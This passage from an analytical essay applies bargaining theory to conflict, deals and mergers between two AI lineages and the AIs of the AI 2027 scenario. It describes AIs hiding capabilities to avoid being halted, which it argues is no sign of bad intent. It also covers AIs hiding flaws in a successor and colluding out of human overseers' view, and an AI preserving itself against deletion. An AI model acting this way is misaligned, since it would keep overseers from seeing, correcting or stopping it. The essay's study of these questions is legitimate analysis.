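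Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so each must know something that the other doesn't. They could share this information by talking, but each wants good terms as well as peace. If claiming to be strong got B a larger share, B would make the claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing from it.

Revealing an advantage can also destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and had planned around it. The Russians would not have believed a bare claim that Japan's chances were that good, and explaining the plan might have ruined it. An AI that had found a hole in its rival's security would face the same difficulty, because proving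 that the hole existed would let the rival close it.

A party may risk war deliberately. Suppose A makes a single final offer without knowing whether B's chance of winning is 0.4 or 0.1. A strong B will accept 32 units and a weak one will accept 8. If A offers 32, it avoids war and keeps 68. If it offers 8, it keeps 92 when B is weak, but when B is strong there is a war, which is worth 48 to A. If the two cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 70 on average, so A does better by making it even though it leads to war half the time.

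Common descent should reduce this problem. A and B both know a good deal about their ancestor and could study old copies of it, but those copies would reveal little about what either has learned since. AIs might also let each other inspect their programs. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton note that earlier research on mutually transparent agents neglected private information, and they add conditional disclosure to the models. For example, B might reveal a weakness only if A had already bound itself not to exploit it, but this works only if A can make a binding promise.

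### Promises that a stronger party would break

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) considers hidden information a poor explanation for long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. He concentrates on cases where both sides know everything relevant and fight anyway.

Suppose A will soon finish training a new version of itself, which will raise its chance of winning a war against B from 0.6 to 0.9. War will then be worth 72 to A and 8 to B. If they split the 20 units saved by peace equally, A will get 82 and B will get 18. War today is worth 32 to B, so B will attack now unless A can bind its future self to better terms for B.

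A could promise B 40 units permanently. Both would gain, since A would keep 60 and war today is worth only 48 to it. But once the new version is ready, A will not settle for less than the 72 it could expect from fighting. B can therefore count on at most 28, which is less than the 32 it could expect from fighting today. Bargaining can fail in this way even if B does not fear an attack, because B, like the declining states Fearon describes, fears the peace it will have to accept later.

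Powell shows that bargaining breaks down in this way when the shift in power is larger than what peace would save. Here A's prospects in war improve by 24 units and peace saves only 20. If A's chance rose only to 0.8, its prospects would improve by 16, and it could credibly leave B as much as 36. Peace would then be possible, though A would have to take less than half the savings.

A might also compensate B in advance. Suppose 100 new units arrive every year, war would destroy a fifth of them, and A's new version needs one more year of training. A could give B all 100 units this year and 28 a year from then on, while war now would give B an average of 32 a year. If B plans for ten years, it expects 352 units from the deal and 320 from war, so it accepts. Over eighteen years the totals are equal, and over any longer period B does better by fighting. An AI that plans for centuries is therefore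 more likely to attack in this case than one that plans for a decade, even though people usually expect patience to make cooperation easier.

A merger completed today would solve the problem, because it would leave no separate A to demand better terms. This is an advantage over a partition. But A and B have to finish the merger before A finishes its new version. If the merged successor is only half built by then, A can abandon it.

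Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's framework to conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability, and expects large shifts in power for three reasons. Developers keep training AIs with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up their own improvement. All three could affect A and B, but they would shift power between them only if one improved faster than the other.

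Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities. Something similar happens in the AI Futures Project's second scenario, where shutting down most of the world's AI computing power keeps the balance between the three AIs stable while they build their arbiter.

### Surprise attacks and disputed chips

Power can also shift because one side attacks first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust a promise of peace without a sheriff to enforce it, and the prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

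Suppose A and B are contesting 100 units, and fighting would destroy 20 of them. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it strikes first and 0.45 when B does, striking first is worth 60 units to A and 44 to B, and no division of the 100 gives both of them that much. With a smaller advantage, 0.7 and 0.5, striking first is worth 56 and 40, which leaves only 4 units of room for a deal. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of possible deals than eliminate it, and points out that the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. Two AIs able to disable each other's computers within minutes might have less room for a deal.

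The disputed resources may be a source of power. If the 100 units are computer chips, each chip that B gives up makes A stronger and may lead to another demand. This doesn't always end in war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which small concessions change the balance of power only slightly, and the weaker side keeps conceding without fighting. War is a danger when a concession changes the balance abruptly, like giving up a mountain pass. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points in the chance of victory guarantees war. Powell finds jumps of that size implausible for territory. They seem less implausible for AI if the disputed chips are the last ones A needs for a major training run.

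This also limits how A and B could carry out a merger. In *AI 2027* the two sides replace their machines in stages. Each stage has to leave the balance of power roughly unchanged, or the side that falls behind will have a reason to stop and attack.

### Expensive peace and divided lineages

Keeping the peace can use up more resources than fighting. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Suppose again that 100 units arrive every year and that war would destroy a fifth of them every year. If A and B split the units 60 to 40 but spend 15 and 10 a year on defenses, they have 45 and 30 left, which is less than each would expect from war. Powell's argument counts against partition but not against a merger, because a merged successor has no rival to deter.

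Powell also considers a state made up of factions, which is relevant to lineages because drift can continue within each of them. Suppose an older and a newer version of A compete to run the lineage, and whichever is in charge controls 80 percent of its resources. The older version is in charge now. It has an even chance of staying in charge if A makes peace, but will certainly stay if A fights and wins.

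Under a 60-40 division, the older version can expect 30 of A's 60 units. War gives it a 60 percent chance of controlling 64 of the 80 units that survive, which is worth 38.4 units on average. It would prefer peace only if A's share were at least 76.8 units, but B would rather fight than let A have more than 68. A deal that benefits lineage A as a whole can therefore fail because the version negotiating it expects more from war.

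### Prizes that cannot be shared

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, such as Fearon's example of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. But Fearon doubts that such disputes explain many wars, because the loser can accept money or a concession on another issue, or the parties can draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to decide which family gets a construction contract.

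Powell goes further, arguing that indivisible prizes are another case of promises that nobody can enforce. Suppose A and B want a single data center worth 100 units that they can't divide. War would destroy 20 units of its value and give A a 60 percent chance of winning what is left, so war is worth 48 to A and 32 to B. A lottery with the same odds destroys nothing, so it is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Both sides prefer the lottery before the draw. But if A loses, it has nothing, and war would still be worth 48 to it. Unless something stops A from attacking then, B gains little by winning the draw.

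Lineages might face this problem over control of a single powerful system, or over who makes the final decision on a successor's design. If nobody knows how to build a successor that pursues two sets of values at once, control of the successor is indivisible too.

### Objections to the merger in *AI 2027*

Gatlen thinks the two AIs in *AI 2027* would have good reasons to cooperate. The Chinese AI, built by DeepCent, is weaker but could still do serious harm by getting China to bomb American data centers or by persuading the world to shut both AIs down. Gatlen estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that it has enough influence to make a deal worthwhile, assuming that negotiating has no drawbacks. All of Gatlen's probabilities are intuitive guesses. The objections are about whether the two AIs could carry out the deal.

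The weaker AI can't check the stronger one's work. If Agent-5 does most of the design, it could hide something in the successor that DeepCent's AI isn't clever enough to find. Gatlen compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay full price for a good one.

Suppose A offers B a successor that will spend 40 units on B's project, but B fears that A has rigged it to spend nothing. War is worth 32 units to B, so B will accept only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the successor is honest. A can make up for some doubt by offering more, but it won't offer more than 52 units, because it would rather fight than keep less than 48. If B's confidence falls below about 62 percent, B will reject any offer A is willing to make.

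Gatlen also objects that a model's values are bound up with the rest of its network and may be very hard to extract and transplant. Gatlen estimates a roughly 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this for its own values with 99 percent accuracy. The AIs may not have that long, because human overseers may grow suspicious or someone else may build a stronger model in the meantime.

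Gatlen proposes a lottery over which AI gets deleted. Suppose open conflict has a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10 percent chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. In the lottery, Agent-5 has an 80 percent chance of surviving and DeepCent's AI has a 20 percent chance. Each AI doubles its chance of taking control, and their relative odds stay the same. Nobody has to extract or combine values, because the winner keeps its own.

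But the lottery has the same flaw as Powell's, in a more extreme form. Gatlen asks how each AI could be sure that the loser had been deleted without giving either one the means to delete the other early. It is also unclear how the two could let chance decide with no stronger third party to enforce the result. The loser of an ordinary dispute might accept defeat to protect what it still has, but an AI facing deletion has no such reason unless it cares about something the winner will preserve.

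Gatlen's objections are stronger against a hurried merger between unequal AIs than against mergers in general. Lineages A and B might have more similar abilities and more time, and their shared design might make it easier for each to understand the other's networks. The estimate of a year also assumes that the AIs need an almost perfect copy of their values. B might accept a rough copy if the alternative were a 60 percent chance of losing everything.

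### How quickly coordination might improve

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, expects AIs to become better than people at coordinating, but only gradually. He made this argument in an online discussion with Dai that partly inspired *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Barnett thinks people will probably hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans. A perfectly coordinated coalition of AIs would therefore not arise while people were still in charge, and their more intelligent descendants could deal with that problem. If AIs began to act more and more as one agent, people would notice early and could pull back. Until then, Barnett expects law and trade to hold, since even powerful agents usually lose less by relying on them than by going to war.

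One reply to Barnett was that gradual progress can still end in a single agent. Barnett had also cited as evidence that current AIs can't merge, but Dai pointed out that engineers routinely merge models by combining their parameters. Barnett had meant merging the values of two agents, and doubted that combining parameters does that reliably. Dai then asked why the limits of today's models should be strong evidence of how easily future agents could merge their values. Dai also doubted that a solution would necessarily exist once people had handed over control.

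Barnett could be right about the pace even if Dai is right about where it leads. In that case, A and B would for a time be able to badly damage each other but not yet able to merge, and bargaining seems most likely to fail during that period. Barnett is more hopeful about it, expecting A and B to rely on institutions they could use without merging.

They might also agree on part of a deal early. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that accept some verifiable constraints at first and put off a full commitment until they have learned more or developed better ways to bind themselves. A could commit now to leaving B at least 32 units and negotiate the rest later. If B could rely on that promise, it would have no reason to attack before A's new version was ready.

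### Bargaining between unequal parties

A deal can also go badly for the weaker side even when bargaining succeeds. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and an AI dividing a stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for people gives them a share only because it needs what they supply or because they could damage it. Mohseni proves that these two kinds of leverage together limit how large a share the AI will agree to leave them.

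Suppose lineage A would lose 30 percent of its output without lineage B's help, and B could destroy another 20 percent in a conflict. A would then concede at most half of the resources to B. If A later learned to do without B and found defenses that cut the possible damage to 5 percent, it would concede at most 5 percent. B might well accept, because a fight could leave it with even less. The agreement would be peaceful and waste nothing, but B would be left with very little. Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which can be very low.

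Mohseni's model also has a version of the shifting-power problem. People can halt the development of a more capable AI, and do so if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the current one. Halting may deprive both sides of something that a credible promise would have preserved. Mohseni's advice, which would also apply to B, is for people to secure such promises while they still have leverage, since the stronger party will largely dictate any later terms.

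If B would attack on learning how strong A's new version will be, A has a reason to hide that strength, even if A means to treat B well. Mohseni similarly proves that highly capable AIs will all hide their abilities, including those that share human goals, if people would halt any such AI they identified, such AIs are not too common, and hiding is easy enough. Concealment is therefore not evidence of bad intentions. Fearon's bluffing parties exaggerate their strength to get better terms, whereas A would pretend to be weak to gain time.

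Parts of this work don't carry over to two AI lineages. Mohseni judges a bargain by whether people end up better off than they were before AI existed, but B has no comparable period before A's ancestor existed. People can supply labor and institutions that an AI may need at first, whereas A and B may be able to do each other's work from the start, which would leave B with less leverage than people have. B also couldn't halt A's development without sabotage or war, unless it controlled something like A's chip supply.

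Other differences make peace between lineages more likely. Several of Goldstein's reasons to expect war depend on how unlike people and AIs are. People and AIs may analyze the same evidence differently and so disagree about who would win. They may also struggle to agree on limits to a war, because such limits usually protect something both sides have, such as civilians or cities, and AIs may have neither. Two lineages with a common ancestor would probably reason more alike, and both would have data centers and stored copies of their parameters that they could agree to spare.

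Mohseni also assumes that AIs will need people less and less as they grow more capable. Two AI lineages, however, could overtake each other. If neither can predict which will be stronger next year, neither has a clear reason to attack now, but that would change as soon as one expected a breakthrough.

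## What a combined utility function is, and when fixed bargaining weights fail

If A and B avoid all these dangers and agree to build a successor, they have to decide what it should maximize. Dai and Alexander assumed a weighted average of the parties' utility functions. A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this, but only for parties that hold the same beliefs about the world.

### Harsanyi's theorem

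Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive Harsanyi's result about how to judge what is good for a whole society from two assumptions about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The first is that every individual's ranking of prospects, and the group's, follows expected utility theory. Among other things, this means that each ranking covers every pair of prospects and that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change their order. The second is a Pareto condition. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. It follows that the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

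Two fair coin tosses show why the utilities have to add up. Suppose a successor can complete A's project, B's project, both or neither, and each party cares only about its own. The first toss decides between completing both projects and completing neither, and the second decides between A's alone and B's alone. Each party has an even chance of getting its project either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and by the Pareto condition the successor must be too. The two tosses therefore have the same expected utility for the successor. If its utility for completing neither project is set at 0, its utility for completing both must equal its utility for A's alone plus its utility for B's alone.

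When a choice affects only A, the Pareto condition requires the successor to follow A's preferences, including those among gambles, so its utility for what A gets must be proportional to A's own. The same holds for B. The successor's utility is therefore one constant times A's utility plus another constant times B's, and these constants are the bargaining weights.

Critch derives the same formula from geometry, without assuming that the successor follows expected utility theory. Each policy the successor could follow is a point on a chart, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The parties can toss a biased coin to choose between any two policies, so every point on the straight line between two available points is also available, which makes the region of available points convex. Pareto optimal policies lie on the region's upper right edge. For any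 point on that edge, we can draw a straight line through it that has the whole region on or below it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which that policy scores highest.

Some philosophers reject the Pareto condition as a moral principle when outcomes are uncertain. It is easier to defend in a negotiation, since A and B are unlikely to agree to one policy if both expect to do better under another. But the condition doesn't determine the weights, so the parties have to choose them some other way.

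### Why a 60-40 average needs a common scale

A bargaining weight sets how much a lineage's utility counts in the combined function, not what share of the resources the lineage gets. In the original dispute, a successor with weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would spend all 100 units on A's project, because each unit adds more to the combined utility there. Equal weights would leave it indifferent between all divisions, and no weights would make it prefer a 60-40 split.

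If returns diminish, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a compromise, but the split depends on how fast returns diminish. If each party's utility is the square root of the units spent on its project, A's project gets 69 units. If it is the logarithm, A's project gets exactly 60. So weights of 60 and 40 produce Alexander's 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks only if the utility functions have the right shape. Critch suggests altering the parties' utility functions very slightly to curve the edge of the chart, which would let them aim for a particular compromise.

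The weights also mean nothing until A and B agree on their scales. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, setting a utility scale means choosing two outcomes as its end points, and a different choice would describe the same preferences equally well. If A multiplied all its utilities by ten, its behavior would not change. But in a 60-40 average with B's unaltered utilities, A's would now count fifteen times as much as B's instead of one and a half times, which is the same as giving A 94 percent of the weight.

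One remedy is to rescale each utility function so that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone, as *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) does. For an AI that serves many people, the blog post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* similarly recommends normalizing each person's utility function and adding them up. But the result of equalizing the ranges depends on which outcomes are included. Suppose A's and B's utilities both run from 0 to 100, and then A remembers a possible catastrophe that it rates at −900. A's range is now 1,000, so rescaling it to match B's gives A's preferences in the dispute a tenth of their former weight.

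Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, concludes in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* that utility functions alone don't determine how to combine agents. The agents also need something like a shared idea of what is fair.

### Lineages that still share most of their values

Lineages with a common ancestor may find it easier to agree on a scale. Suppose that after drifting, A's utility is 0.9c + 0.1a and B's is 0.9c + 0.1b. Here c is what both inherited from their ancestor, a is what only A has come to value, and b is what only B has. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the combined function is

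0.6(0.9c + 0.1a) + 0.4(0.9c + 0.1b) = 0.9c + 0.06a + 0.04b

The inherited part keeps its full 0.9 whatever the weights are, and the parties compromise only on a and b. They can also use c as a yardstick, by setting their scales so that a unit of it is worth 0.9 to each. (This is only a convention. If drift had doubled how much A cares about everything, none of A's choices would reveal it.)

It doesn't follow that A and B want nearly the same outcomes. Suppose a unit of resources can produce either one unit of c or some larger amount of a or b. What happens to the 100 units depends on how large that amount is:

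| Amount of a or b from one unit of resources | A's best use | B's best use | The 60-40 successor's best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All on c | All on c | All on c |
| 12 | All on a | All on b | All on c |
| 20 | All on a | All on b | All on a |

When the amount is 12, a unit of resources is worth 1.2 to A if spent on a and 0.9 if spent on c. A on its own would therefore drop the inherited goal completely, and B would do the same in favor of b. Their best outcomes have nothing in common, even though nine tenths of each utility function is the same. Both are still better off merging. The successor produces only c, which is worth 90 to each party, whereas if they split the resources 60 to 40 and acted separately, A would get 72 and B would get 48.

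When the amount is 20, the shared goal no longer affects what the successor does. A unit of resources is worth 1.2 to it if spent on a, 0.9 on c and 0.8 on b, so it spends everything on a and B gets nothing. Changing the weights wouldn't lead it to spend on c, because one party always has at least half of the total weight, which makes that party's 2 per unit worth at least 1, more than the 0.9 from c. Diminishing returns would make these shifts less extreme.

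All this assumes that c is exactly the same for both lineages. Drift could produce two versions of c that agree on every familiar outcome and differ only on strange ones that neither lineage has encountered. A correlation between fitted utility functions, like those that Gilg and colleagues calculated, would hardly be affected by the difference, because it averages over many ordinary tasks. A capable maximizer looks for the highest-scoring outcome it can reach, which may well be one of the strange ones.

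### A successor for parties that disagree about the facts

The lineages may also have come to hold different beliefs, in which case fixed weights stop working. Critch analyzes this case, as do Critch and Russell in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). The two parties build a machine that repeatedly observes something and then acts, remembering everything so far. They agree about what the machine can observe and do, but may disagree about how the world works and what the machine is likely to see. Each knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change its own.

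The argument from the chart still applies, so a Pareto optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. But each party now calculates its expected utility using its own probabilities.

Critch turns this sum into a single decision problem. In this imaginary problem, someone tosses a hidden coin before the machine starts, and it lands heads with a probability equal to A's weight. If it lands heads, the world works as A believes and only A's utility counts. If it lands tails, B's beliefs and utility apply instead. A machine that can't see the coin has an expected score equal to the weighted sum, so the best policy for this problem is Pareto optimal for A and B.

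Such a machine would treat its observations as evidence about the coin. When it sees something that A thought likely and B thought unlikely, heads becomes more probable, and heads is also the case in which A's utility counts. After a series of observations o, it picks the action that maximizes

w_A × P_A(o) × E_A(action) + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B(action)

Here w_A is A's starting weight, P_A(o) is the probability of those observations under A's beliefs, given the machine's earlier actions, and E_A(action) is the utility A would now expect from the action under those beliefs. The terms for B are defined the same way. The value of an action depends on what the machine will do afterward, so Critch solves the problem backward from the last step. If the parties share all their beliefs, P_A(o) and P_B(o) are always equal, the ratio between the weights stays fixed, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

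Otherwise priority can shift quickly toward whichever lineage predicts better. Suppose the successor starts with weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B and tests a new chip design. A gave the design a 20 percent chance of working, and B gave it 80 percent. It works, so the successor multiplies A's weight by 0.2 and B's by 0.8, then rescales them to sum to 1, which leaves A with 0.27 and B with 0.73. After a second such result, A has less than 0.09. B's weight is now above 0.8, the point at which the successor would abandon the joint project and spend everything on B's own. A accepted these terms because it expected the tests to go the other way, and it might now regret them.

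### The cake example

Critch and Russell illustrate the result with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

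No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is r, the robot scores giving her the whole cake at 30r, giving Bob the whole cake at 30(1 − r), and halving it at 20r + 20(1 − r), which is always 20. The color doesn't enter into these scores, so unless two options tie, the robot treats a red cake and a green one alike:

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
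|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed, between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts it in half | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed, above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Starts at 1/2 and shifts | Gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob | 27 | 27 |

When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, and the robot could use the color to break the tie. But Alice would still never get more than half the cake, so she can't expect more than 20. When her weight is 2/3, the same is true of Bob.

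The weights start equal, and seeing a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the color. If red and green cakes are equally likely, Alice and Bob each get 15 on average, less than they would get from halving every cake. The policy is Pareto optimal only according to the beliefs they held when they agreed to it.

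### Pooling beliefs and values

A simpler successor would have one set of beliefs and one utility function, each an average of the parties' own. In a note at the end of the 2008 proposal, Dai defines the merged AI's goal by a linear combination of the parties' probabilities and a linear combination of their utilities. Given equal weights, such an AI would think red and green equally likely and cut the cake in half, even though Alice and Bob would both have preferred the bet.

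Economists had already found that this problem is general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. If the group also adopts any belief that all its members share, and its decisions are always Pareto optimal, then its beliefs must always match those of one particular member.

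Letting members hold vaguer beliefs doesn't help much. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who find some probability estimates more plausible than others without settling on one. A planner who obeys the Pareto condition still has to ignore somebody unless there is an estimate that everyone finds most plausible, and even a tiny difference of opinion can force this. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the condition that the group may rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. Everyone's preferences can then count only if all members share a single precise estimate.

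One response is to weaken the Pareto condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. Both prefer to fight, but only because each is at least 85 percent sure he will win. Gilboa and colleagues see no reason for society to endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. Lineages A and B were in the same position when they both preferred war because their estimates of who would win conflicted. Gilboa and colleagues restrict the condition to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities, and show that this restricted condition leads to the double averaging that Dai proposed.

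Even the restricted condition can go wrong when the parties have different private information. Suppose that in a three-horse race, A knows that horse 1 can't win, B knows that horse 2 can't, and each thinks the other two horses equally likely to win. Both give horse 3 a 50 percent chance, so both are indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet on the other two together. If they pooled what they knew, they would be certain that horse 3 would win. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this problem complementary ignorance in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. They also note that averaging beliefs and then updating on new evidence generally gives a different answer from updating first and then averaging.

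*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) avoids the mismatch with updating by averaging the utilities linearly and the beliefs geometrically, which means multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. This also helps with the horses, because any horse that one party has ruled out gets a probability of zero, which leaves only horse 3.

The restricted condition suits a planner who wants what is best for society, but A and B have no planner above them. Each will sign only a deal that looks good by its own beliefs, so they will be drawn to bets as Alice and Bob were. Yet if A is eager to bet that a chip will fail, B should wonder what A knows. Critch avoids this by assuming that both parties have already taken each other's beliefs into account. He lists trade in information as an open problem. In such a trade, B might give up some bargaining weight to see A's data. Critch also warns that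 parties may misreport their beliefs to get better terms.

Bets should matter less between lineages than between strangers. A and B started with identical beliefs, so much of their disagreement probably comes from what they have learned since, and they could reduce it by exchanging data. Fixed weights might then be nearly good enough. But training can also change a model's beliefs without giving it good evidence, and exchanging data wouldn't necessarily undo that.

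### One agent or a device for settling bets

The impossibility results don't apply to Critch and Russell's machine because it evaluates Alice's expected utility using Alice's beliefs and Bob's using Bob's, so it never needs a single set of beliefs about the world. This makes it less obvious that the machine is a single agent with its own utility function.

Critch offers two interpretations. In the first, the machine settles bets between the parties, and its policy leaves no further bet on its observations that both would want to make. In the second, the machine treats the hidden coin as a moral question. Either the world works as A believes and A's goals are right, or the world works as B believes and B's goals are right. The machine then appears to learn what is right by observing the world. Critch calls the coin a fiction, but suggests that something similar might happen in people who feel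 they have found the answer to a moral question.

A successor can be a single consistent maximizer even when its makers disagree about the facts, but the terms of their bet become part of its values. Suppose the robot believes that red and green cakes are equally likely, and has one fixed utility function that depends on the color. For a red cake, the function is 0.9 times Alice's utility plus 0.1 times Bob's, and for a green cake the weights are swapped. A robot that maximizes this function does exactly what the shifting weights require, but it cares about the color of the cake, which matters to neither Alice nor Bob.

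### Committees whose members hold vetoes

Instead of building a successor, A and B could form a coalition like those Ngo describes and each keep a veto over joint decisions. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that a committee of this kind has a reason to turn itself into a single maximizer. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
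|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. No utility function describes the choices they make together. They won't swap between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, in either direction, so all three pizzas would need the same utility. But they would trade mushroom for pepperoni, which means pepperoni would need a higher utility than mushroom.

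They can do better by signing a contract before the offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni with another. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. Suppose the contract turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni over many evenings. The net effect is a swap of ten mushroom pizzas for ten pepperoni, and each gains 10. Similar gains remain available until the committee's choices fit a single ranking, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximizer is stable.

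The idea came from Soares, whose dialogue has a similar example about a market. One trade would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Each trade leaves someone worse off, so the market rejects both. If Alice and Bob accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and could give one to Bob. Soares expects competent agents to find a way to get gains like these.

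Wentworth and Lorell admit several gaps in their argument. Their committee members plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The members also share beliefs about which offers will come. If John and David expected different offers, there might be no probabilities that suited both, although they could perhaps add a bet to the contract. Enforcement is also difficult, as it was with Powell's lottery, because John has reason to back out if he is the only one to lose his veto.

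Sami Petersen rejects the conclusion itself in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent with incomplete preferences can't rank some pairs of options, like the committee with anchovy and mushroom. Petersen proposes that such an agent look ahead over the whole series of choices and follow a plan that no other available plan beats. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. It also doesn't have to fill the gaps in its preferences. If a mule that can't compare hay with water starts walking toward the hay, its destination becomes predictable, but it still hasn't come to prefer hay. New options that the agent never considered may make its choices look more like those of an agent with a complete ranking, but Petersen proves that this effect is limited.

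A coalition of A and B that planned ahead could therefore avoid waste without fixing a permanent exchange rate between their goals. If they had fully foreseen a situation and held the same beliefs about it, the coalition might act just as a merged successor would. By the argument from Critch's chart, any plan that wastes nothing is also the best plan for some pair of weights. The coalition would differ from the successor when something unforeseen happened, because A and B would then have to bargain again.

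## Who gets how much: bargaining weights, lotteries and threats

A merged successor needs bargaining weights from the start, but weights in proportion to strength, which Alexander suggested, can lead one party to reject the merger. In the original dispute, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give all 100 units to A's project. B expects 32 units from war, so it would rather fight than merge. Any other unequal weights also leave one party with nothing. With equal weights, A and B still have to tell the successor which division to pick.

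### Drawing the weights by lot

One remedy, proposed on the online forum LessWrong, is to bargain over a lottery. A and B agree on the probabilities of different pairs of weights, and the successor draws one pair at random and keeps it permanently. If the draw favors A with probability 0.58 and B with probability 0.42, A expects 58 units and B expects 42, so both expect to do better than by fighting. Powell objected to lotteries because the loser can still attack, but this objection has little force here if the successor makes the draw after A and B have handed over everything they own.

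A and B could instead tell the successor to spend 58 units on A's project and 42 on B's. The expected number of units for each is the same, and neither risks getting nothing. This matters if returns diminish. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) study two parties disputing land, where each extra acre adds less than the one before. Both prefer a share equal to their chance of winning to a winner-take-all contest at the same odds. If A's utility is the square root of its units, for example, a share of 58 gives A a utility of about 7.6, while a 58 percent chance of all 100 gives an expected utility of only 5.8.

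But if A and B both have square-root utilities, they don't need a lottery, because fixed weights of 0.54 and 0.46 lead the successor to choose the 58-42 split. The lottery is most useful for prizes A and B can't divide. It also gives the successor a complete goal, which covers resources nobody has found yet, whereas an instruction about 100 units covers only those units.

Dai's first proposal had a similar flaw. In 2008 Dai proposed averaging the parties' probabilities and utilities. By 2009 Dai had replaced this rule with cooperative game theory, which studies what players will agree on when they can make binding agreements, arguing that only a solution of this kind gives each AI enough incentive to merge. An average can fairly summarize what two AIs want and still leave one of them worse off than if it had stayed out.

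Dai meant the merger to replace courts, not bargaining, and the requirement that everyone gain still leaves much to bargain over. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that many theorems show players who can commit themselves can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. The theorems don't determine which of these outcomes the players should choose, so A's share could still be anything from 48 to 68.

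### The Nash bargaining solution

The best-known way to pick one outcome comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a dispute to two things: the pairs of utilities that the parties could reach by agreement, and the pair they get if they don't agree. He then listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet:

- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
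- Restating a party's utilities on another scale changes nothing.
- Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway changes nothing, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

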